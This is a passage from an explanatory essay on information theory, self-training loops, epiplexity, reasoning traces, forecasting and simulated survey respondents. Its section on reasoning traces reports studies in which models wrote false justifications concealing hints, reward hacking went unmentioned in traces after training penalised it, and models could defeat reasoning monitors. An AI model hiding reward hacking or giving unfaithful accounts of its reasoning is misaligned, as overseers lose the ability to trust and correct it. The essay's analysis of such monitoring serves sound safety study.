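If D narrows eight possibilities to two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so D carries 2 bits about X. If D is independent of X, the mutual information is zero.

Li and colleagues apply this to training. In their notation, X is the source that the model should capture, such as the facts about a town or the correct answers to a set of problems. D is the finite dataset that the developers have, and Z is the trained model, meaning the values of its parameters. Training also uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the data, but these have no connection with X. So X can influence Z only through D, and anyone who already has D learns nothing more about X by inspecting Z. In symbols, I(X; Z | D) = 0. The data processing inequality then follows:

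I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

The proof uses the chain rule, which allows us to count the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in either order:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D)

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z)

The last term of the first line is zero, so I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; Z) can't be larger than I(X; D). The subtracted term is the information about X that the data still provides once we know the model, which is the information lost in training.

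### A model that trains on its own output

Suppose that in round t a model Z_t generates a dataset, and its developers train the next model, Z_{t+1}, on that dataset and nothing else. Everything in the new dataset comes from Z_t and random numbers, so the same argument gives

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

If the first model has learned only that a town has between 9,000 and 11,000 inhabitants, it can write a million sentences about the town's population, and some will contain the right number, but nothing shows which ones. Random sampling makes the sentences more varied but adds no information about the population, because the random numbers don't depend on it.

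Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reach a similar conclusion from the formula that training minimises. If Q is the old model's distribution over texts and R is the new model's, the average loss on the old model's output is

H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R is from Q. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. Real successors differ from their predecessors because samples are finite and training is imperfect, but there is no reason to expect the differences to be improvements.

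Li and colleagues trained a judge model to decide whether replies met a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a certain format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to compare against, and they repeatedly trained it on its own earlier verdicts. Its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything, even though the replies had not changed and its criticisms looked reasonable in each round.

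They present this as just what the inequality predicts, which is a little too strong. The inequality implies that the judge could not have become better informed about which replies were good, but not that it would become harsher. A judge that drifted towards accepting everything would have fitted the inequality equally well. The account is brief and gives no acceptance rates, but it shows how far such a loop can drift while each step looks sensible. At the end point, where the judge rejects every reply, its verdicts carry zero bits of Shannon information about which replies are good.

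### What an external signal can add

Many training loops that use generated data do improve models. Li and colleagues explain this by adding a variable S for an external signal, which affects what the model learns but does not depend only on the model's own outputs. S might be the result of an experiment, a proof checker's verdict or the score from a judge that the developers keep fixed. The trained model now depends on both D and S, so the limit becomes

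I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The last term is the information the signal carries about X beyond what the data already contain. If the data have narrowed the eight possibilities in the earlier example to two, a signal that identifies the right one adds 1 bit. If the signal is right only 90% of the time, it adds about 0.53 bits. A signal that only repeats what was in the data adds nothing, however reliable it is.

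The same reasoning applies to each round of a loop, with the current model Z_t in place of D, so the signal must carry information that Z_t lacks. This is why Li and colleagues insist that a judge must not change along with the model it judges. A judge that developers keep retraining on the model's output gradually stops being external. Random sampling is still useful because it supplies varied candidates for the signal to select from.

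The formula gives an upper bound on what a model can learn, and the model may learn far less. The formula is consistent with the data processing inequality, which holds when the input includes both D and S.

### The puzzle of AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that learned to play without any human games. Its neural network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide 800 simulated lines of play, and it prefers the moves that this search explored most. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules then determine the score, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training moves the network's estimates closer to the actual results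 and its move probabilities closer to those of the search. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better moves for the network to learn from.

The network started with random parameters. Over nine hours it trained on 44 million games against itself, generated on 5,000 specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, after four hours. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. Apart from the rules, its makers supplied only minor details, such as the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of games.

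In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask where the information in the trained network came from. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, yet the network has tens of millions of parameters.

Zenil and colleagues point out that self-play is not a closed loop, because the rules and the definition of a win stay fixed whatever the network does. The rules are therefore an external signal, but they contain very little information in Shannon's sense. If they take up 300 bytes, that is at most 2,400 bits. The scores of the 44 million games add nothing to that, because anyone who has the rules and the moves of a game can work out who won. By this count, AlphaZero learned at most a few thousand bits about chess, which is clearly a poor description of what happened.

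A short program could play perfect chess using only the rules. The method, called minimax, considers every move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, assuming that each side always picks its best option. But chess has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), and looking at each of them once at Stockfish's speed would take more than 10^31 years. AlphaZero's network is far longer than the minimax program and plays imperfectly, but people can run it.

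### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues trace the puzzle to an assumption in Shannon's theory that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect play from the rules of chess alone.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had made a similar point about encryption. An intercepted coded message carries exactly as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the decoded text, because unlimited computation could decode it. But an ordinary reader learns the plans only from the decoded text. Xu and colleagues therefore define "usable information" as the information a given family of prediction methods can extract. Decoding the message increases usable information, which they describe as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data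 Checklist* (2024) gives a better description, which is that the processing makes existing information more usable but creates none, so the theorem still holds.

Zenil and colleagues have a simple example in which we can calculate the difference. Suppose a file lists eight boxes and marks the one that contains a prize. The file as a whole settles where the prize is, so it carries 3 bits. A reader who has time to check only b of the entries learns, on average,

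3 − ((8 − b) / 8) × log₂(8 − b)

bits. That is 0 bits with no checks, 2 bits after four checks and all 3 bits after seven. The file stays the same throughout, and only the reader's access to it grows.

Finzi and colleagues also separate the patterns that a limited observer can learn from the part that looks random to that observer. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to possible datasets within a time limit T. Each such program provides a way to compress the data. The sender first transmits the program, which takes |P| bits, and then the data in a code based on its probabilities, which takes log₂ 1/P(D) bits. The best program, P*, makes the average total as small as possible:

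P* minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(D)]

where E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. The two parts of the minimum then get separate names:

epiplexity: S_T(D) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(D) = E[log₂ 1/P*(D)]

Epiplexity is the length of the best affordable description of the patterns in the data, and time-bounded entropy is the unpredictability that remains. (S_T has nothing to do with the external signal S.)

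Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that treats the coin as fair might take 20 bits, and encoding the tosses would take another 10,000. A program that also records the bias might take 30 bits, but encoding the tosses would then take only about 4,690. The second program has the smaller total, so if no other program does better, the data contain only 30 bits of learnable structure (the epiplexity) and about 4,690 bits of randomness (the time-bounded entropy).

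Unlike Shannon entropy, time-bounded entropy and epiplexity can both grow when a computer only follows fixed rules. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 256-bit seed produces a million-bit string, the string's Shannon entropy is still at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the whole string. Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, on the standard assumption that secure generators exist. The string's epiplexity stays very small, because no efficient program can find a pattern in it.

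Searching through all programs is impossible, so they estimate these quantities by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods plots the network's prediction error during training and measures the area between the curve and its final level. If the error falls slowly over a long period, the network has learned a lot of structure. If it drops at once or never drops, there was little structure to learn. This estimate is typically several times larger than the one from their more rigorous method, but the two usually rank datasets in a similar order, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute numbers. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally gives developers a signal that takes little compute, which they would need to steer training directly.

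### Three simple rules

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea using elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1 and all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns a next value to each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

They took rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained networks of the kind used in language models to predict the last row from the first. The first row completely determines the last. For an observer with unlimited time, the last row therefore contains no additional information under any rule. The networks, however, got very different results:

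- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so the pattern just shifts sideways and flips. The networks quickly learned to predict it almost perfectly. Both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produces rows that look random. The networks made no progress however long they trained, so time-bounded entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero.
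- Rule 54 produces shapes that travel along the row and collide. The networks kept improving as they got more computing power, but much of the row remained unpredictable. Time-bounded entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of work to apply. So computation can create structure for a limited learner, but it can just as easily create noise or something trivial. We can't tell how much a model can learn from generated data by looking at how much data there is or how much computation it took to generate.

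In a further experiment with rule 54, the researchers applied the rule 64 times. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out a series of 16 rows that led up to it. With little computing power, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly overtook them, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had found the short solution, which is to keep applying the rule. The direct networks did not have enough computing power to do that, so they needed a longer list of facts about which shapes occur and what happens when they meet. Similarly, AlphaZero's network stores a great deal about chess because nobody can run minimax to the end of the game.

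Some evidence suggests that epiplexity measures something useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of human chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out how the players had reached it. The second format had higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, models first trained on that format were clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position, though about equally good at chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee that a model has learned anything relevant to a particular task. It also does not guarantee that the patterns match anything in the world, since the rows produced by rule 54 have a lot of structure but contain no facts about any town.

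### Chess, mathematics and the population of a town

Computation can reveal what follows from the data we already have, but we need contact with the world to settle a fact that the data leave open. The data leave a fact open if two possible worlds could match on all the data but differ on that fact. No processing of the data can then tell us which world we are in, because a program given the same input has the same chance of producing any given output in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio of its output is exactly 1.

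In chess, the rules determine whether a position is a forced win. A program trained by self-play, such as AlphaZero, can therefore provide good evidence about this to people who could never do the full calculation, although its evaluations are estimates and may be wrong. But the rules do not determine which openings people like to play. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered the twelve most popular human openings, but they needed a database of human games to identify them.

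Mathematics is mostly like chess. The axioms and rules of inference determine what is provable, so a program can find a new proof without observing anything, and mathematicians can learn a lot from it. But more computation from the same axioms can't settle every question. For example, if the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. And finding out whether physical space obeys Euclid's geometry requires measurement.

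Whether a program can work out a town's current population depends on what the records contain. Suppose the last census counted 10,000 people, and complete records since then show 900 births, 800 deaths, 300 arrivals and 250 departures. The population is now 10,150, and a program that calculates this has revealed a consequence of the records. Now suppose nobody recorded arrivals and departures. One town with these records may have gained 2,000 people when a factory opened, while another with identical records may have lost 2,000 when a mine closed. A model that has only the records cannot tell the two towns apart, even if it generates a thousand estimates or simulates every household. Counting the residents on a few randomly chosen streets would help, because the counts would probably differ between the towns.

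The model's estimate may still be reasonable if its training data include many similar towns, but the model is weak on unusual towns, just as AlphaPot is on unusual pots.

It is often hard to know whether data contain the answer to a question. Satellite photographs might contain enough clues to work out the population, though nobody has yet found out how. An encrypted register of residents looks like random noise to anyone without the key. So neither one failed attempt to find the answer nor a precise answer from a model shows whether the data contain it.

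### Do the two papers disagree?

Li and colleagues say that a closed loop can't gain information, while Finzi and colleagues say that computation can create it. These claims are compatible because they are about different quantities. By information, Li and colleagues mean I(X; Z), the Shannon information that a model carries about a source outside it. Finzi and colleagues mean how much structure a limited observer can learn from data, wherever the data came from. They accept the data processing inequality and state that what AlphaZero gained was not Shannon information.

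The two papers differ over why a verifier is useful. Li and colleagues count a proof checker as an external signal that adds information beyond D. But a checker's verdict follows from the axioms, the rules of inference and the proof itself. If the model already has all of these, I(X; S | D) is zero, for the same reason that the scores of AlphaZero's games added nothing to the rules of those games. If the model lacks the rules of inference, the checker can add at most the few bits needed to state them. The formula doesn't explain in either case why a million verdicts would be more useful than ten.

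Zenil and colleagues define the information accessible to a limited observer as the most that any procedure within a given computing budget can extract from the data about the source. This amount can grow with the budget, but it can never exceed the Shannon information in the data. On this view, a proof checker is valuable because it supplies verdicts that the model could not reliably have worked out itself. An experiment supplies a result that nobody could have worked out from the data, even with unlimited time.

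Li and colleagues also write that synthetic data improve a model only when an external signal shapes the loop. This seems too strong if "improve" includes getting better at things the model could already work out slowly. Suppose a model multiplies large numbers correctly when it writes out every step, but not when it has to answer at once. Its developers could collect its worked answers and train it to give the products immediately. No external signal is involved, and the model learns no new facts, but it becomes more useful. (If it had been making mistakes in the written steps, it would learn those too.)

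Epiplexity doesn't measure whether a model has learned anything true. An elaborate program could generate records of an imaginary town in which families, jobs and house moves follow intricate patterns. A model might learn a lot of structure from them, but it would be no closer to knowing how many people live in a real town.

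## What are a model's reasoning traces and scenarios evidence of?

A model asked to multiply two large numbers may write out its working before it answers. A reader can treat this reasoning trace as an argument and check each line to see whether the product is right. A developer may instead read it as a report of how the model arrived at the product. The working may also be a cause of the answer, since models often get more answers right when they write something first. A trace can be useful in one of these ways but not in the others. For example, a flawless proof may show nothing about how the model found it, and a model may still answer correctly more often with a trace full of mistakes than with no trace.

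### The trace as an argument

Anyone who can check every step of an argument doesn't need to trust whoever produced it. But few readers check every step, and in a long argument small risks of error add up. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being valid and the errors are independent, the chance that all are valid is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Mathematicians can avoid this problem with a proof checker such as Lean. They write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In the summer of 2026, a team of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2). According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and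 produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

People can trust the result without reading those lines, as long as they check that the statement of the theorem means what they think it means and that the checker works. The statement is one line long. In a technical companion, Anthropic describes it as the only mathematics that people wrote during the run, although the proof built on existing libraries. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A badly chosen intermediate statement could have wasted their time, but it could not have made the checker accept a false theorem.

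The checker is a program, so it can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and made it accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Anthropic's team also ran its proof through a second, independently written kernel, which makes it much less likely that a single bug let a mistake through.

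Checking the statement is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists several infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, each with its own definition. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version that dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of its staff. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of which were minor. Mathematicians had relied on those arguments for years, so a human proof that nobody has checked line by line also deserves some caution.

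Physicists usually have no such checker. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests AI agents on unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. It gives them the tools a physicist would use and grades only their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 right. Several of its correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model had found.

When two final answers differ, at least one is wrong, but the answers alone don't show which. A written derivation lets a physicist look for the line where the two calculations first differ and decide which one is wrong. In these cases the model's output was good evidence against an expert-written answer key. The reference answers in other tests have problems too. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations.

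Physicists also have to recheck some problems where the model's answer matches theirs. If they recheck only the mismatches, the model's score can rise but never fall, because they would miss any mistake that both had made. Such mistakes are probably rare for calculations with one exact answer, but rechecking a few matching answers at random would give some idea of how rare.

### The trace as a report

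A reasoning trace can be incomplete even if every sentence in it is true. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), tested this by giving two models questions with hints about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was added, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

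In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to follow the hints, but they often wrote false justifications for the answers instead of mentioning the hints.

Exame also describes a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who point out that a hint can shape a model's written steps without being named in them. A trace might reveal the hint's influence by, for instance, spending most of its length arguing for option C. For some models, more than half of the traces that the hint test counted as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. So the 25% is a good estimate of how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly mentioned a hint, but the other 75% of traces were not necessarily useless as reports.

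Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. Researchers can ask a model whether one river is longer than another and, in a separate conversation, whether the second is longer than the first. If the model keeps answering yes to both and gives different reasons each time, something neither trace mentions, such as a tendency to say yes, probably determines the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test than ordinary ones but still produced some unfaithful traces.

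Researchers can also alter the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut a trace short, inserted a mistake or paraphrased it, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same after most of the trace is removed, the removed part wasn't necessary for it. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was relying on that step. The results varied by task as well as by model, so a single figure can't describe how faithful a model is.

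The way developers reward a model can make its reasoning traces less reliable as reports. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures. During training, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related words in the traces became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the traces were hidden from the training process, the wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

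Someone who only counted words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. To see how the evidence from a single trace changes, suppose that 10% of solutions were hacks at the start and that honest solutions never mention hacking. A solution whose trace didn't mention hacking would then have had about a 1.2% chance of being a hack. By the end, 12.6% of solutions would have been hacks and more of them would have had traces that didn't mention it, raising that chance to about 5%. The absence of any mention would still have been evidence of an honest solution, but considerably weaker evidence. A trace that did mention hacking would have been as informative as before.

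Other companies have had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected three Claude models. (CoT, or chain of thought, is another name for a reasoning trace.) In some of OpenAI's training runs, the models that assigned scores could also read the traces. OpenAI concluded that this had not made the traces less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research mostly agrees in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. These findings are compatible with Google's, because a grader that can read a trace may still give a score that hardly depends on it, and then hiding something in the trace would do little to raise the model's score.

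Even an accurate trace can mislead its reader. In a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule violations by GPT-6 Astra. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The reasoning may have offered plausible excuses for violations that were obvious from the actions alone, but OpenAI, which published the figures, did not explain the result or give the number of records. In other tests, reading the trace helped monitors find problems they missed when they saw only the actions. A monitor therefore needs to be tested with and without the trace, on records whose violations are already known.

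Traces may remain useful partly because models sometimes need them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises Google's finding that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but that doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, a reader has a better chance of seeing how it reached its answer.

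### The trace as a cause of better answers

Writing before answering helps a model by letting it do more calculation. A single run allows only a limited amount, but a model that writes 500 tokens first gets 500 more runs, and each can use what the earlier ones wrote. This explains why networks that wrote out intermediate rows of a cellular automaton could overtake those that tried to jump to the last row. The intermediate rows in that experiment were correct, so it does not show whether they had to be.

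*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on small models that had to find paths through mazes. A*, a standard search algorithm, solves such mazes. It keeps a list of squares to explore next and always picks the one with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. A log of these choices is a reasoning trace that a program can check step by step. The researchers trained models from scratch, some on mazes and solutions alone and others on mazes, correct A* traces and solutions.

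The traces improved the models' solutions considerably. But models trained entirely on correct traces still produced invalid ones, even for mazes they solved. The researchers also trained models on corrupted data, in which each maze came with an unrelated trace followed by the right solution. These models solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct traces, and did better on kinds of mazes that differed from the training examples.

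The steps in a swapped trace were about a different maze, so they can't have helped by working out the path. *Position* (2025), a follow-up, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than what the steps mean. It also reports that reinforcement learning helped the models solve more mazes without necessarily making their traces more valid. For models trained on swapped traces, accuracy rose while validity stayed very low. Developers who choose traces for further training because the final answer was right can therefore end up training on invalid steps.

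Related experiments suggest which patterns are easy to fit. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models on traces from more and less efficient strategies for finding shortest paths through layered networks. Training on inefficient traces could produce better results than training on optimal ones. The models were more confident about the next token in long traces with small, regular steps. A shortcut saves steps, but each step may be harder to predict. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that the length of a trace was only loosely related to how hard the problem was, again in models trained on A* traces. A long trace is therefore weak evidence that a problem was difficult or that the model worked on it carefully.

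The maze experiments used small models trained on one kind of puzzle, so they don't show that a large language model's steps are usually irrelevant. Such a model has learned from a lot of text in which later sentences depend on earlier ones, and tampering with its traces sometimes changes its answers. But the experiments found that accuracy can improve just as much when the steps are nonsense, so a gain in accuracy from writing a trace doesn't prove that the steps are valid.

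A user who only wants the answer can rely on the model's test accuracy with reasoning traces switched on. Anyone who plans to reuse the steps, such as a formula from the middle of a derivation, has to check them separately.

### Why a detailed scenario is weak evidence

Models also write scenarios, which are accounts of how some future event might come about. Suppose an engineer asks for a story in which a dam fails. The model describes a week of heavy rain, a floodgate that jams, and a night operator who is away from the control room when the alarm sounds. The story may feel more believable than the bare claim that the dam could fail, because each event leads to the next. But every added event makes the whole less probable, or at best leaves it unchanged:

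P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

If the chance of such a week is 10%, the chance that the gate then jams is 5%, and the chance that the operator is then away is 20%, the whole story has a probability of 0.1%.

Even without AI, people sometimes judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every outcome that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. A language model can quickly add convincing details to a scenario, which can make this mistake more tempting.

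A scenario shows at most that something is conceivable, not that it is possible. A model could describe a gate jamming in a way that the gate's design rules out. If an engineer checks the drawings and finds that the gate can jam that way, the drawings are the evidence, and the scenario was useful because it helped the engineer know where to look.

That can justify a higher estimate of the danger. Suppose the engineer had estimated a 0.5% annual risk of failure from the causes already on a list. If the jammed gate is another cause, with an annual risk of 0.1%, and the causes never coincide, the total becomes 0.6%. Failure from a jammed gate is still less likely than failure in general, but the story added a cause that the estimate had left out.

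Counting the generated stories in which the dam fails would not help the engineer estimate the risk of failure, for the same reason that counting tumours in generated brain scans would not show how common tumours are in patients.

### Forecasts and their track records

A forecast assigns a probability to an event that people will be able to check. One outcome can hardly refute a forecast of 70%, since the forecast allows for the event not happening. But if a forecaster has given 70% to 100 events and about 70 of them occurred, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level, and someone with no other information can reasonably adopt the forecaster's next 70% as their own probability.

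Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 30% of all questions turn out "yes", a program that answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help predict which events will happen. A calibrated forecast of 70% on such a question is much more useful because it raises the odds of "yes" from 3:7 to 7:3, a likelihood ratio of about 5.4.

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) scores both properties in FutureEval, its comparison of AI systems with people. The questions concern events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers during training. This is an advantage over testing a model on past events, where a good score may only show that its training data included news of the outcomes.

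*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The score is based on the logarithm of the probability each side gave the actual outcome, and a negative score means the bots did worse. In four seasons from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored between −8.9 and −20.03. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent.

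The summer gap is not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal, because the p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, which makes the results compatible with a true difference of up to about 6 points in either direction. The results are hard to reconcile with a lead like the 20 points the professionals had a year earlier.

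Other contests have had similar results. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In September, AI systems placed first and second in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI and which no AI had won before. Progress has also been faster than Metaculus expected in February, when it projected that AI would pass professional forecasters by mid-2027.

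Given these results, it makes sense to take a top bot's probability about as seriously as a professional team's on questions like these, which have clear answers within months. But this record belongs to particular systems. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots made the forecast much worse. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in the summer.

The record is also much less informative about rare events. Suppose a bot gives a probability of 1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters, when the true probability is 3%. There is about a one in five chance that no more than one of them happens, in which case the bot will look well calibrated despite understating the risk by a factor of three. Forecasts about the distant future are even harder to judge, because a record built on events a few months away may not carry over to events decades away.

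A forecasting bot usually gives reasons along with its probability, but the contests score only the probability. A bot might correctly put the chance of a rail strike at 80% but blame a pay dispute when the drivers' real grievance is their shift patterns. If the bot had a good record, the railway would be justified in telling passengers to make other plans. It would still want to ask the drivers about their grievances before offering them more money, because the record doesn't show whether the bot's reasons are right.

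## Can simulated respondents stand in for real people?

A railway that wants to know its drivers' grievances can survey them or prompt a language model to answer as a driver would. Prompting a model is faster and cheaper, and surveying people has become harder. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, only about 0.5 to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in the debate. Its rival Gallup has also begun to research simulated respondents.

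Simulated drivers might get the average opinion right and still misjudge how younger drivers differ from older ones, or what any particular driver thinks.

### How a language model takes a survey

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced a method they call silicon sampling. They turned the records of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, into short first-person texts giving details such as age, race, ideology and party. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability that the model GPT-3 gave to each candidate's name.

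They used descriptions from a representative survey because the people who write on the internet are not typical of the population. If B is a description and V is a vote for a certain candidate, then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all the descriptions. The survey supplies P(B), which is how common each kind of person is, and the model supplies P(V | B), which is how that kind of person votes. A model trained mostly on young people's writing can therefore still give a good national estimate, provided that it is right about how older people vote.

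Later studies give the model much more information about each person. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, built digital twins of the people who took three of its surveys. According to Pew's *Methodology* (2026), each prompt contained the person's demographic details, their recent votes, 71 further items from a 2025 survey, and a model's comments on what these facts suggested about them. The twin then answered one question at a time, and the researchers added each answer to the prompt to keep later answers consistent.

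Researchers simulate experiments in a similar way. They show simulated people different versions of a message and compare the average answers.

### Averages

Argyle and colleagues got fairly accurate vote shares from GPT-3. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real participants. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with a real share of 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play different people and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were also close to those in the real survey.

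Pew's results were much worse. Its researchers used two models to simulate the same 6,700 people for a January 2026 survey. *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports an average error of 11.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 for GPT-5.1. A random sample of 6,700 real people would usually be within a point or two. One reason for the difference may be that Argyle and colleagues asked about votes, which are easy to guess once the prompt includes the person's party. Party is less useful for predicting answers to many of Pew's questions.

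The two models also made different mistakes. Everyone in the GPT sample was dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 70% of the Opus sample and 69% of real adults. But when asked whether most big issues have clear solutions, 57% of the GPT sample and 56% of real adults said yes, compared with 25% of the Opus sample. Pew found no topic on which one model was consistently better, so a researcher without the human answers could not have known which model was more accurate on a given question.

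Simulations have done better at ranking consumer products. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. The model writes what a customer might say about a product, and a program converts the text to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the method reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90% as reliably as people themselves do when asked a second time. That may be enough for a company choosing between two toothpastes, but even a correct ranking doesn't show how many people would buy either one.

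### Spread and differences between groups

An average can be right even if every individual answer is wrong. If half the population rates a group at 10 and the other half at 90, a model that always answers 50 gives the correct average but reproduces none of the disagreement.

Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's ratings varied less than real people's. Regression coefficients estimated from the simulated data also often differed significantly from those estimated from the real data. A regression coefficient measures how an answer changes with one trait when the others stay the same, such as how much more warmly churchgoers feel towards some group than non-churchgoers of the same age and party do. Social scientists often run surveys to estimate such coefficients, so accurate averages alone would not make the simulation useful to them.

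Pew's twins also left out much of the variety in real answers. *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) found that 47% of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys. For example, 13% of US adults have visited ten or more foreign countries, but only 1% of the twins said they had, and 6% of adults have trouble falling asleep every day, but none of the twins said they did.

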